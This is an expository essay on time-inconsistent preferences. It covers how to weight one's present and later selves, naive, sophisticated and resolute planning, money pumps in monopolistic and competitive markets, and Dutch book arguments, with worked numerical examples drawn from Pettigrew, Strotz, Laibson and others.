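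The result still depends on how we count selves. If Aneri has just one present self and one later self, and weights them by connection, the later self can't get more than half the weight, because nobody is more closely connected to her present self than that self is. She should then choose conservation. But if we count a separate self for each of the thirty years she would spend in the police, and the present self counts as 1 and each later self as 0.1, the later selves together get 3/4 of the weight, which is exactly the point at which the two jobs tie. If the connection were slightly stronger, she should choose the police. Viganò complains that Pettigrew never makes clear what a self is, and this matters here because dividing the same career into one self or thirty can change the advice.

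### Choices that bring their own approval or regret

Cheragh, a friend of Chinara's, is also thinking of writing a novel. It would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then think the novel poor and regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will regret not writing it. Some invented utilities show the structure of her choice.

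| | Life with the novel | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheragh now | 8 | 5 |
| Cheragh later, if she doesn't write it | 8 | 5 |
| Cheragh later, if she writes it | 4 | 6 |

Each later self prefers the life she didn't choose, so advice to avoid regret can't help her.

Bykvist discusses a case of the same form, in which a person will regret marrying if they marry and regret staying single if they don't. He proposes that we judge how good a life is for someone only by how they would feel about it if they led it, and ignore how they would feel about it if they led the other life. If Cheragh writes the novel, she will rate her life 4, and if she doesn't, she will rate it 5, so on this view the life without the novel is better for her.

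The proposal can even go against a preference that both selves share. Suppose a person who led the first of two lives would rate it 0, which is neutral, and the second −2. If they led the second, they would rate the first 8 and the second 6. Both selves prefer the first life, yet Bykvist judges the second to be better because the person would like living it and would be neutral about living the first. This is hard to accept at first. He supports it with a simpler case, in which a person would hate both lives equally if they led the first and love both equally if they led the second. Neither self prefers one life to the other, but the second is plainly better for the person.

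Bykvist assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout a given life, and he sets aside conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. Cheragh can therefore use his rule to find which life would suit the person living it, but the rule gives no separate weight to what she wants now. Pettigrew's average includes a separate weight, a, for her present self. Writing the novel then scores 8a + 4(1 − a) = 4 + 4a, and not writing it scores 5, so she should write it if a is greater than 1/4.

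Other choices lead people to approve of whichever option they took. The fourteen-year-old in Harman's example would be glad to have had a child now, and equally glad to have waited. In Pettigrew's adult version, Deborah has decided to have a baby but is carrying a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But once she had a child, she would love him so much that she would prefer having him to having any other, including the healthy one she could have had.

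Suppose Deborah now rates conceiving at once 2 and waiting 9, and whichever child she has, her later self will rate life with that child 10. If her present self has weight a and her later self has weight 1 − a, conceiving now scores 2a + 10(1 − a) and waiting scores 9a + 10(1 − a). The later terms cancel, so waiting scores higher as long as her present self has any weight. To argue that she will be glad she didn't wait, Deborah has to compare the child she will love with one who will never exist. The weighted average leaves out that comparison because each later self rates only its own life.

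### Fixed and shifting weights

So far each person has made one choice at one time. If Fernando can choose again at seventy, it matters whether he uses the same weights as at forty. Suppose that at forty he assigns a utility of 10 to a payment to charity and 0 to a payment to his children, and that at seventy he reverses these figures. Whatever his age when he chooses, he gives his utilities at forty a weight of 0.6 and his utilities at seventy a weight of 0.4. Charity then scores 6 and the children score 4 at both ages, so he never departs from his plan.

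Now suppose he always gives 0.6 to the self who is choosing and 0.4 to the other.

| | Charity | Children | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, at forty | 6 | 4 | charity |
| Fixed weights, at seventy | 6 | 4 | charity |
| Weights favouring the current self, at forty | 6 | 4 | charity |
| Weights favouring the current self, at seventy | 4 | 6 | children |

The inconsistency returns, even though he has learned nothing new and has applied the same rule each time. The present-aim theory is the extreme case, since it gives the current self a weight of 1 and every other self 0. Parfit's weights have the same effect because each self is most closely connected to itself. Favouring the current self a little, as Pettigrew permits, also has this effect. An agent who uses such weights can also be led into losing trades, though Pettigrew denies that this alone makes the agent irrational.

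Fixed weights avoid the problem because they combine all the selves' utilities into a single function that stays the same for life. But Fernando at seventy has to give more weight to values he has abandoned than to those he holds. Equal weights would be fairer, but here they give each option a combined utility of 5, so they don't favor either one.

In 2015 the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a parallel result about groups. They considered groups whose members each discount exponentially, and so choose consistently alone, but at different rates. Any way of combining the members' utilities that respects unanimous preferences makes the group's choices inconsistent over time, unless it lets one member decide everything.

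For example, Maya has a daily discount factor of 0.9 and Tom has one of 0.5. They choose together by averaging their utilities. On day 0, they compare 10 units on day 10 with 13 units on day 11. Maya gives day 10 a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, and Tom gives it about 0.001. On average, the 10 units are worth about 1.75 and the 13 units about 2.04, so they plan to wait. On day 10, both give that day a weight of 1. The 10 units are now worth 10, while the 13 units are worth 11.7 to Maya and 6.5 to Tom, for an average of 9.1, so they take the 10 units.

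Ten days ahead, Tom barely cared about either payment, so their plan reflected Maya's patience. When the first payment fell due, he cared as much as she did. Together they behaved like the present-biased agent, though neither of them was present-biased.

The result assumes that the group applies the same rule afresh whenever it chooses. Maya and Tom could instead keep using the weights from day 0, as Millner and Heal suggest a society might. They would then stick to their plan. But on day 10, Maya's utilities would have more than 99% of the weight, and Tom would have almost no say in how they spend the money.

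## Planning for a later self who will disagree

An ordinary savings account would let Fernando change his mind at seventy, no matter how he weighs his two selves when he is forty. He therefore has to think about what he will do later as well as what he wants now.

Suppose a man of forty has 10 units of money to set aside until he retires. He can lock it in for charity now, but the provider charges 2 units for the guarantee, so charity gets 8. Or he can keep all 10 in an account and decide at seventy whether to give it to charity or to his children. At forty he wants charity to get as much as possible. At seventy he will want his children to have the money, but he will still care enough about charity to prefer giving it 10 rather than 8.

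| Outcome | Rank at forty | Rank at seventy |
|---|---|---|
| Charity gets 10 | first | second |
| Charity gets 8 | second | third |
| Children get 10 | third | first |

We can solve the problem by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. Fernando makes the last choice at seventy, and only if he has waited. He then has 10 units to give to charity or to his children, and he prefers his children. So if he waits, charity will get nothing. At forty he is choosing between 8 units for charity and none, and he should lock the money in.

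A naive agent plans as if later selves will carry out the present plan. A naive Fernando waits because he expects to give charity 10 units instead of the 8 he could lock in, but when he retires he gives the money to his children. A sophisticated agent predicts what later selves will choose and picks the best plan they will follow, so a sophisticated Fernando locks the money in. A resolute agent carries out a plan because they adopted it, even though their preference has changed. A resolute Fernando waits, and at seventy he gives all 10 units to charity, although he would rather his children had them.

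The economist Peter Hammond analysed a similar choice in 1976. A potential addict would most like to try a drug and then stop, and would least like to become addicted. But once he has tried it, he will prefer to continue. If he is naive, he doesn't foresee this change and becomes an addict, whereas a sophisticated agent foresees it and never tries the drug. The reversal doesn't come from discounting, and the same reasoning applies to any change of preference that the agent can foresee.

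Foresight also makes Fernando's choice depend on an option he doesn't want. If the account allowed gifts only to charity, he would wait, knowing that charity would get all 10 units. He pays for the lock only because his later self could give the money to his children, the outcome he likes least at forty.

### Spending a fixed sum

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied someone who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a period and chooses the best plan by today's preferences, but can reconsider later. Suppose Ines has £120 to spend over three days and always gives later days half the weight of the present day. Her utility from a day's spending is its logarithm, so a 10% increase is worth the same to her whether she starts from £20 or £60. On the first day, her best plan is to divide the money in proportion to the weights 1, ½ and ½, which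 gives £60, £30 and £30.

On the second day she has £60 left. That day now has a weight of 1 and the third day still has ½, so she spends £40 and leaves £20. If she is naive, this surprises her. Strotz calls people who don't notice the inconsistency "spendthrifts", and notes that people often resolve to start saving next month, after one last treat.

Strotz thought someone who did notice could respond in two ways. They could commit themselves in advance, as he did by having his university salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, even though he could have used the interest he gave up. If no commitment was available, they could use what he called consistent planning, which means looking for the best plan among those they will actually follow.

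His solution for the second case was that the person should act like an exponential discounter, at the rate at which their weights are falling at that moment. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this was wrong. A sophisticated Ines knows that tomorrow she will spend two thirds of whatever she has left. If she leaves an amount s, the last two days get 2s/3 and s/3, and their total value to her today is

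½ log(2s/3) + ½ log(s/3) = log s + a constant.

She can't change the constant, so she chooses s to maximise log(120 − s) + log s. She leaves £60, as she did when she was naive. The coefficient on log s is 1, the sum of the weights on both later days, so how much she spends depends on all her weights and not just on how steeply they fall at first.

### When foresight changes saving

Pollak's result is that, with logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated agents always save the same share of their wealth. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, extended it to utility functions of the form

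u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ).

The number θ measures resistance to substitution over time. Someone with a high θ strongly dislikes spending much more on one day than on another. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1. Groneck and colleagues prove that an agent with inconsistent preferences saves a larger share when sophisticated than when naive if θ is above 1, and a smaller share if θ is below 1. (In the last two periods the shares are equal.) Ines's spending on the first day follows the same pattern:

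| θ | Naive Ines | Sophisticated Ines |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | £80.00 | £82.76 |
| 1 | £60.00 | £60.00 |
| 2 | £49.71 | £49.27 |

A present-biased person who learns about her bias does not necessarily save more to make up for her later overspending, and the case θ = ½ shows why. A naive Ines leaves £40 and expects to spend £20 on each of the remaining days. A sophisticated Ines knows that on the second day she will spend 80% of whatever she leaves. By her first-day values, that uneven split is as bad as losing a tenth of the money and dividing the rest equally.

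Foresight therefore affects her as a loss on her savings would. Each dollar she saves does her less good, which is a reason to spend more today. But her later days will also be poorer than she thought, which is a reason to save more. The first reason is stronger when θ is below 1, because she doesn't much mind uneven spending, and the second is stronger when θ is above 1. They cancel out at θ = 1. The direction of the effect is the same whether her later self would save too little or too much by her present standards, because either way that self would divide the money badly.

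Governments might hope to increase saving by teaching people about their own inconsistency. According to the theorem, that would work only on people whose θ is above 1. Even for them, the effect doesn't keep growing with θ, because anyone with an extremely high θ divides the money almost equally whether or not they foresee the change. Groneck and colleagues find that the result still holds when investment returns are risky, but not when future wages are uncertain or people can't borrow freely.

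It fails because the later self no longer spends a fixed share of the money. If the share depends on how much money there is, the present self can influence it by leaving more or less.

### Selves as players

Strotz compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest surviving brother divides the income from an estate, then dies before the next division. Before he loses control, he can set up a trust that his brothers can't undo, or be especially generous to his favourites. In 1968 Edmund Phelps and Pollak studied a similar problem as a game between generations, each of which cares about its descendants but gives extra weight to itself. In 1997 David Laibson applied their model to a single consumer who can avoid spending some wealth on impulse by keeping it in an asset that takes time to sell.

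*Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences* (Gabrieli and Ghosal, 2009) defines such a game formally. The players are the agent's selves at each date, and each self's options depend on what earlier selves left. A strategy specifies what a self would do after every possible history. In a solution, no self can increase its own utility by switching strategies, whatever has happened before.

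In the main example, the first self passes an asset to the second, who decides how much to keep for a third date. Over some range, the more the second self receives, the less it keeps for the third date. If the first self cares enough about that date, then beyond some point it wouldn't want to pass on more of the asset, even if more were free.

A present self may also leave the later one less money to thwart its plans. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Luke, who values his working life but realises that he will later prefer to retire and go fishing. He might save less now so that his later self can't afford to retire.

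Sometimes backward induction doesn't produce a best plan. Suppose Fernando can leave any amount up to 10 units for his retirement, but loses whatever he doesn't leave. At seventy he will give the money to charity if it comes to less than 6 units, and otherwise to his children. At forty he wants to leave as much as possible while staying below 6. Leaving 5.9 is better than leaving 5.8, and 5.99 is better still, so no amount is best. If his later self were indifferent at exactly 6 units and gave them to charity, he could leave 6. But when there are several selves, settling a tie in a way that suits one may create the same problem for another. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973 that backward induction can fail in this way. They proposed looking instead for an equilibrium, in which each self's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

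There can also be too many solutions. Ravi has the same present bias as Ines. Exercise lowers his utility by 6 units on the day and raises it by 10 the day after. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½ × 10 = −1 to him, so he would rather not. But exercising on any later day is worth ½ × (10 − 6) = 2 to him now, so he would like to start tomorrow.

If there is no last day, two very different patterns are both equilibria. In the first, Ravi never exercises. Each self expects later selves to skip exercise regardless of what it does, so exercising would only make it 1 unit worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that each seem well suited to a person's concerns but together serve them badly.

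In the second pattern, Ravi exercises every day, but if he ever misses a day, he gives up for good. Skipping today would save him 1 unit, but he would lose the 2 units he expects from tomorrow's exercise and the benefits of every day after that, so he exercises.

The second pattern depends on his really giving up after a lapse. If he expects to forgive himself and start again, he can skip today without putting tomorrow at risk. The pattern also fails if he knows which day will be the last. He will skip that day whatever has happened, so he has nothing to protect on the day before and will skip that too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. The saving model of Groneck and colleagues, in which the agent's life has a fixed last period, has only one solution.

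### The case for resolve

A resolute Fernando gives 10 units to charity, while a sophisticated one gives 8 and loses 2 to the provider. Both his selves prefer the first outcome. Gains of this kind are central to the philosopher Edward McClennen's defence of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He thought a person's selves could cooperate on a plan that leaves each of them better off than if they guarded against one another. He argued that sophistication is a poor standard of rationality if it leaves both selves worse off.

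Strotz had taken the opposite view, that it isn't rational to follow a plan "just because" it was optimal at an earlier date if it is no longer the best one available. At seventy, Fernando has already saved the 2 units by avoiding the fee, so keeping to the plan now would only take the money from his children. On this view, he can keep the benefit of his younger self's trust without honouring that trust.

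Another philosopher, David Gauthier, proposed that someone who has already had the benefit of a plan should still carry it out if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. Suppose that at seventy Fernando values each unit given to his children at 1 and each unit given to charity at 0.3. Carrying out the plan is then worth 3 to him. Without the plan he would have locked the money in, which would have been worth 2.4, so by Gauthier's test he should give the money to charity.

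But the margin is only 0.6, and he could gain 7 by breaking the plan. The result also depends on what he would have done without the plan. If he would have waited anyway, his children would have had the money, which is worth 10 to him. By that comparison, adopting the plan left him worse off, and he has no reason to keep it.

Michael Bratman starts from the function of intentions, which is to let people treat a question as settled. People need this because they have little time to deliberate and must arrange other activities around what they have decided, so it is reasonable for them not to keep reopening the question. This explains why Fernando shouldn't reconsider his pension every morning, but not yet why he should keep to a plan after reconsidering it and finding that he prefers something else.

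For such cases Bratman adds a condition about regret. A person has reason to hold firm if, once the plan is complete, they would be glad they had done so and would regret having given in. His example is a pianist who has dinner with a friend before each evening's performance. A second glass of wine would spoil his playing. Both before the meal and after the performance, he prefers having only one glass, but at the table he wants the second.

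### Temptation and lasting change

The pianist's case is one of temptation. Economists often mean something similar when they talk about changing utility functions. Shefrin (2025) gives the example of people who put a task off until tomorrow and, when tomorrow comes, put it off again. The pianist disagrees with his plan for about an hour, but he supports it before and after.

But he needs a reason at the table, where he wants the wine. Suppose he has the same present bias as Ravi, the second glass is worth 6 units to him, and playing well is worth 10. At the table, he values the wine at the full 6 but the performance at only 5. Reminding him that he will be glad to have played well doesn't change these values, because the 5 already includes that benefit.

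So Bratman must also claim that people who make plans care about how they will look back on them. If the pianist has this concern, his expected regret is a further reason to refuse the wine. If he doesn't, he may still have Ravi's reason, since he eats with his friend every night and giving in tonight may make him give in tomorrow.

Strotz also trusted people's judgement more when they chose well in advance. He would have let someone make binding decisions about their own saving and spending as long as the period covered didn't begin for a couple of years. None of the dates would then be near enough to get the extra weight that leads to inconsistent choices.

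Fernando's change of preference has nothing to do with how near the payments are, so distance from them doesn't help. If he keeps to his plan at seventy, he will probably still regret it at eighty, and if he breaks it, he will be glad. Bratman's condition therefore gives him no reason to keep to the plan. He doesn't have Ravi's reason either, because he makes this choice only once and has no later gifts to protect.

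McClennen and Gauthier can still point out that both selves do better than if he had locked the money in. This argument may persuade a man who wants to be loyal to his younger self, as he might keep a promise to a friend who has died. But it also supports some plans he shouldn't keep. Suppose he had saved the money for a political movement that he now thinks is dangerous. Both selves could still prefer to avoid a fee on the gift, perhaps because the provider would spend the fee on something even worse. He would then have the same argument for paying the movement in full, although he now thinks the whole plan was a mistake. The pianist never thinks his plan was a mistake, even while he wants the wine.

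At forty, Fernando also has to ask whether he would be resolute. If p is the chance that he will keep to the plan, waiting gives charity an expected 10p units, while locking the money in gives it 8. If the expected amount is all he cares about, he should wait only if p is above 80%. The pianist can estimate his reliability from hundreds of dinners, but Fernando has no record of how he behaves at seventy. He expects to want the money for his children, to be free to give it to them, and to be glad afterwards that he did. So unless he can offer his later self something in return for keeping to the plan, he should give up the 2 units and lock the money in.

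## Money pumps and what markets do to inconsistent traders

Fernando pays 2 units for the lock, and in return charity gets the rest of the money. An agent whose preferences change can also pay for one outcome, pay again to reverse it, and get nothing for either payment.

In an example of Pettigrew's, Asha's friend has two spare theatre tickets for the same evening, one for *Hamilton* and one for *In the Heights*. Asha prefers *Hamilton* in the morning but *In the Heights* in the afternoon. In the morning, her friend offers her *In the Heights* for nothing or *Hamilton* for £5, and she pays the £5. In the afternoon, he offers to swap the tickets for another £5, and she pays again. She has now paid £10 for a ticket she could have had for nothing. This is a money pump, or Dutch book, because she found each trade acceptable at the time but together they lost her money.

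The friend can do this to anyone whose preference reverses, whatever the cause, as long as they don't see the change coming. If Asha knows in the morning that she will want to swap, she takes the free ticket, because paying for *Hamilton* would leave her at *In the Heights* with £10 less.

Economists have used money pumps to argue that inconsistent preferences can't matter much in an economy. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) describes two versions of the argument. In one, people with such preferences lose all their money and so have little influence on markets. In the other, people rarely trade themselves into poverty, so the preferences that would make them do it must be rare. Both versions assume that inconsistent people would keep meeting someone like Asha's friend.

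### A monopolist's two offers

Laibson's main example has an agent with the same three days, logarithmic utility and present bias as Ines, so we can use her. On day 1 she maximises

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

and on day 2 she maximises

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

She starts with a claim to 3 units on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3, written (3, 2, 1). She can trade only with a monopolist, who makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer on each of the first two days. A unit costs him the same whichever day he delivers it.

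Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the amounts, so on day 1 Ines ranks her options by c₁ × √(c₂c₃). Her starting claim scores 3 × √2, or about 4.24. She gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, so she would like to consume the same amount on both, and she naively expects to stick to this plan. The monopolist looks for the bundle with the smallest total that she will accept in exchange for her claim, which is (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). It also scores about 4.24, so she is indifferent between the two, and a tiny extra amount would make her strictly prefer the new bundle. The new bundle contains 5.83 units in total, and the monopolist keeps the other 0.17 from her claim.

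On day 2, Ines has 1.46 units each for days 2 and 3. She now ranks her options by c₂ × √c₃, which gives her current holding a score of about 1.76. Day 3 has lost half its weight relative to day 2, so she wants to consume twice as much today as tomorrow. The monopolist offers her 1.84 and 0.92 units instead, which also score about 1.76, and she accepts. He keeps another 0.16 units.

Ines ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), less on every day than the (3, 2, 1) she started with. Her original claim already had the two-to-one split she wanted on day 2. She paid the monopolist to replace it with an even split and then paid him to change it back, as Asha did with the tickets.

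If Ines is sophisticated, she judges the first offer by what she will consume after the second. She knows that on day 2 she will accept any exchange that gives her a two-to-one pattern and leaves her day-2 self no worse off. The monopolist therefore gains nothing by offering any other pattern on day 1, so we can assume his offer has the form (c₁, 2c, c). Ines accepts only if c₁ × √(2c²) is at least 3√2, so c₁ × c must be at least 3. The bundle costs him c₁ + 3c, which is lowest under that condition when c₁ = 3 and c = 1. It then costs him 6 units, exactly what her claim is worth, so he can't profit.

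### What competition changes

Suppose many traders compete for Ines's business, and she can exchange a unit of consumption on any day for a unit on any other day. If Ines is naive, she sells half a unit of day-2 consumption for half a unit on day 3, then reverses the trade the next day.

| | Monopolist | Competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| Starting claim | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After trading on day 1 | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
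| After trading on day 2 | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

Ines is as inconsistent as before, but her change of mind costs her nothing because nobody can charge her more than the market price.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general theorem of this kind. In a competitive equilibrium, where prices make supply equal demand, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment. This holds even if consumers are mistaken about their own future behaviour. But the theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the utility of a bundle is the sum of a separate utility for each day. According to Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, each day's utility must also rise with consumption, with each extra unit adding less than the one before, and consumers must know the prices at which they can trade later.

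Every trade at market prices exchanges things of equal value, so Ines can lose only if she leaves some of her money unspent. If she wants to leave less for her later self, she can spend the difference today on something she wants now. Because her preferences are separable, this doesn't change how her later self divides what remains.

Selden and Wei describe an example of Laibson and Yariv's in which this reasoning fails. The day-1 self cares only about c₃, while the day-2 self maximises

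ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂,

where α is between 0 and 1. Let α be ½, let a unit cost the same on every day, and suppose the agent has one unit to spend. If she leaves all of it for day 2, her later self will consume it that day and save nothing. If she leaves only half a unit, her later self will save it all for day 3. She can't consume the other half on day 1 either, because her later self would then no longer save. So she throws half her money away. Laibson and Yariv show that losses of this kind can occur in a competitive equilibrium.

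Transaction costs also weaken the protection. In an earlier version of the paper, *Safety in Markets* (2004), Yariv and Laibson find that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each of the competitive trades in the table carries a fee, a naive Ines pays to reach (3, 1.5, 1.5), pays again to return to (3, 2, 1), and is poorer by both fees. A sophisticated Ines doesn't make the first trade because she foresees that she would reverse it.

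If money pumps remove anyone from the market, they remove people who misjudge how their own preferences will change. The rarity of ruinous trading is therefore poor evidence that inconsistent preferences are rare.

### Trades that every self regrets

A person can avoid every money pump and still lose by trading. Suppose a sophisticated Ines starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) and can exchange units one for one in a competitive market. Laibson shows that she will end up with (3, 2, 1). She still has 6 units in total, so she has not been money-pumped, but all three of her selves would rather have kept the original bundle.

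| | (2.5, 2, 1.5) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day-1 utility: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Day-2 utility: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Day-3 utility: ln c₃ | 0.405 | 0 |

If she refuses to trade on day 1, she will have 3.5 units left on day 2, and her day-2 self will consume two thirds of them. The result will be (2.5, 2.33, 1.17), with a day-1 utility of about 1.417, which is even lower than if she trades. She can't keep the original bundle because she can't stop her later self from trading. Since day 3 will get too little whatever she does, she consumes more today.

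A naive Ines makes the same trades for a different reason. She thinks she is exchanging (2.5, 2, 1.5) for (3, 1.5, 1.5), which would raise her day-1 utility to 1.504. On day 2 she moves half a unit from day 3 to day 2, so she too ends with (3, 2, 1). Both versions of Ines make the same trades because her utility is logarithmic, as in Pollak's result about saving.

The market could solve the problem by selling Ines a contract that fixes her consumption in advance. Laibson lists several obstacles. She has to know that she needs the contract, so it won't help her if she is naive. The contract has to allow for illness, unemployment and other unpredictable events. It will also fail if someone else can undo it, for example by lending her money on day 2 against what it will pay on day 3. And since she can't reverse it, it is dangerous if she is likely to make a mistake in choosing it.

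### When no prices will do

The theorem describes what happens in a competitive equilibrium, but one may not exist. In Gabrieli and Ghosal's example of an asset passed from self to self, the economy's only agent is sophisticated and owns the only unit of the asset, so in equilibrium he must want to hold exactly one unit.

No price makes him want to hold exactly one unit. At any price of zero or more, he prefers to hold less, because his second self would respond to a full unit by leaving too little for the third date. If the price is negative, and others pay him to take the asset, he wants an unlimited amount. Small changes to the numbers in the example don't restore an equilibrium. The lack of an equilibrium does, however, depend on preferences that are not time-separable. *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent* finds that with separable preferences, equilibria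 exist when there are many consumers.

Naive agents cause a different problem, even when their preferences are separable. In an economy made up entirely of people like the naive Ines, each with (3, 2, 1), everyone on day 1 values days 2 and 3 equally but has twice as much for day 2. They will keep these amounts only if they expect a day-3 unit to trade for two day-2 units. When day 2 arrives, they value day 3 only half as much as day 2, so they will keep the same amounts only if the price is one for one. Gabrieli and Ghosal prove that the market can clear on both days only if a representative naive agent's price forecast is wrong in this way. An equilibrium therefore requires a mistaken forecast, which Laibson and Yariv's theorem doesn't allow.

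Selden and Wei offer another condition that rules out money pumps in competitive markets. They call a plan effectively consistent if the naive and sophisticated agent would consume the same amounts at all prices, and if some single, unchanging utility function would also lead to those amounts. The logarithmic Ines meets this condition. With 6 units and equal prices, she consumes 3, 2 and 1 whether she is naive or sophisticated, and so would a perfectly consistent agent who maximised

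ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

An agent never throws money away if it is effectively consistent, meaning that it spends as a consistent agent would. Selden and Wei prove that this is true of some agents whose preferences aren't time-separable. In one family of such preferences, the amount the agent consumes today doesn't depend on the prices of later consumption. But many separable preferences are not effectively consistent, including those of a present-biased agent whose θ is not 1. Separability and effective consistency therefore each cover cases that the other leaves out.

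Effective consistency doesn't protect anyone from a monopolist. Ines is effectively consistent, and she still lost a third of a unit to him when she was naive. Effective consistency also means that no one can detect her inconsistency from her consumption, because a consistent agent could have consumed the same amounts.

### Looking for inconsistency in asset prices

Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, asks whether asset prices would reveal such preferences. In his model, people live for three periods and know that their later selves will want to save less than they now plan. They can buy a short-term bond that pays in period 2 or a long-term bond that pays in period 3. They can also buy what he calls a commitment asset, which pays in period 3 but which they can't sell or borrow against before then.

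We can't tell from the bond prices whether traders are consistent. Suppose a short-term bond that pays 1 unit costs 0.9, and people expect the long-term bond to cost 0.9 next period. The long-term bond must then cost 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 today. If it cost 0.85, its owners could sell it, spend 0.81 on short-term bonds, buy it back next period with the proceeds, and keep the difference of 0.04. Since two of the three prices determine the third, we can always find discount factors with which a consistent agent would pay all three.

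The commitment asset is more informative. Kocherlakota proves that it costs more than the long-term bond if and only if preferences are inconsistent. If the two cost the same, everyone would lock up exactly what they wanted for period 3, and nobody would hold the long-term bond after period 2. He also proves that inconsistent people won't hold both assets at the end of period 2. Anyone who did could sell bonds to consume more in period 2, so the last unit of the commitment asset wouldn't restrain them and they would have no reason to pay extra for it.

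Kocherlakota compares these predictions with two American examples. Education resembles a commitment asset, because people can't sell their future earnings and often find it hard to borrow against them. If people valued the commitment, they would pay more for education and its return would be low. But the estimates he cites range from 6 to 15 percent a year, while shares had returned about 8 percent over the previous century. Individual retirement accounts, which charge a penalty for early withdrawal, return at least as much as other investments because of their tax advantages. Nearly everyone with an education or a retirement account also has money in the bank or a house to borrow against. He concludes that asset markets provide little evidence of inconsistent preferences.

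This evidence is weaker than it looks. Kocherlakota recognises that the tax advantages may be a subsidy that hides what savers would pay for commitment. He also notes that people whose income may fall unexpectedly want assets they can sell, which lowers the price of commitment assets and gives people a reason to hold both kinds. He conjectures that his predictions would still roughly hold if preferences were inconsistent enough. His test also detects only inconsistency that people foresee, because a naive person expects to save as planned and won't pay extra for an asset that forces them to.

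### Does a money pump show that someone is irrational?

Arif Ahmed used money pumps against Parfit's view that people may care less about later selves to whom they are less closely connected. Pettigrew restates the argument as follows. For some people, every day is much like the last, and their connections to later selves weaken in the same way from any day onward. Their preferences, like the present-biased agent's, are time-invariant but not stationary, so they are not time consistent. Anyone with inconsistent preferences is open to a money pump, and anyone open to a money pump is irrational.

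If the last step is sound, far more than Parfit's discounting is irrational. Fernando would be irrational for coming to prefer his children to charity, and so would anyone who gives extra weight to their current self, as Pettigrew permits. Pettigrew thinks that if the weights had to stay fixed, only equal weights would be a principled choice. But people who used equal weights would feel alienated from their decisions, because a barely recognisable self fifty years away would count as much as the one deciding.

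Pettigrew accepts that changing preferences make a person exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational. He starts with the original use of Dutch books, to show that a person's credences at a single time should obey the laws of probability. Suppose I am 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. I will pay £9 for a bet that pays me £10 if Andi is under five feet, and I will accept £4 for a bet that costs me £10 if Andi is under six feet. I am £5 down before we measure Andi. I stay £5 down if Andi is under five feet, because the two £10 payments cancel, or over six feet, because nobody pays anything more. If Andi is in between, I lose another £10, so I lose at least £5 whatever Andi's height.

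My credences would still do better than more sensible ones in some situations. Someone only 70% confident that Andi is under five feet would refuse to pay £9 for the first bet, and would miss a £1 profit if Andi were that short. So the Dutch book shows that my credences would lead me to choose badly if someone offered me those two bets, but I may have no reason to expect that anyone will.

The same is true of Asha's preferences. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, she would have avoided the pump. But if her friend had offered her a free choice of ticket in the morning, with no chance to swap, she would have chosen *In the Heights*, which was worse by the standards she actually had that morning. If she had preferred *Hamilton* all day, she would have ended up with the ticket her actual afternoon self didn't want. Neither fixed preference does better by the standards of both selves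 in every choice she might face.

Brad Armendt and David Christensen defended Dutch book arguments about credences by proposing that the bets matter only because they reveal an inconsistency in what the person thinks, which is irrational whether or not anyone offers the bets. For example, it makes no sense to be more confident that Andi is under five feet than that Andi is under six. But as Pettigrew points out, we don't need a money pump to discover that Asha's morning and afternoon preferences conflict. We need to know whether that conflict is irrational, and the money pump doesn't show this.

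We would need a utility function to judge which preferences do best on average over all the choices Asha could face, and her morning and afternoon functions would lead to different results.

Pettigrew's reply doesn't explain why Asha did badly by every standard she ever held. Both of her selves would rather have had *In the Heights* for nothing than for £10. The sophisticated Ines has the same changing preferences as the naive Ines, but the monopolist can't take anything from her. Being money-pumped is therefore better evidence of poor foresight than of irrational preferences.

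Foresight doesn't prevent every loss, since a sophisticated Ines still trades (2.5, 2, 1.5) for a bundle that all her selves like less. But two perfectly rational people who can't make binding agreements may also end up with a result they both dislike.

### One person or two?

Christensen made a similar comparison in 1991 when discussing money pumps that exploit changes in belief. *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that philosophers have used such pumps to defend principles about how degrees of belief should change over time. Suppose Ben is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and Cara is 40% confident. A bookmaker sells Ben a bet for £6 that pays £10 if it rains, and buys the same bet from Cara for £4. Ben and Cara lose £2 between them whether or not it rains. Nobody would conclude that either of them is irrational, because the bookmaker has only exploited their disagreement.

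If Ben is 60% confident on Monday and 40% confident on Tuesday, the bookmaker can make the same £2 from him alone. To call him irrational, we need a further reason why his opinions on different days should agree when his and Cara's needn't. It isn't enough that Ben bears the whole loss, since he and Cara might share a bank account.

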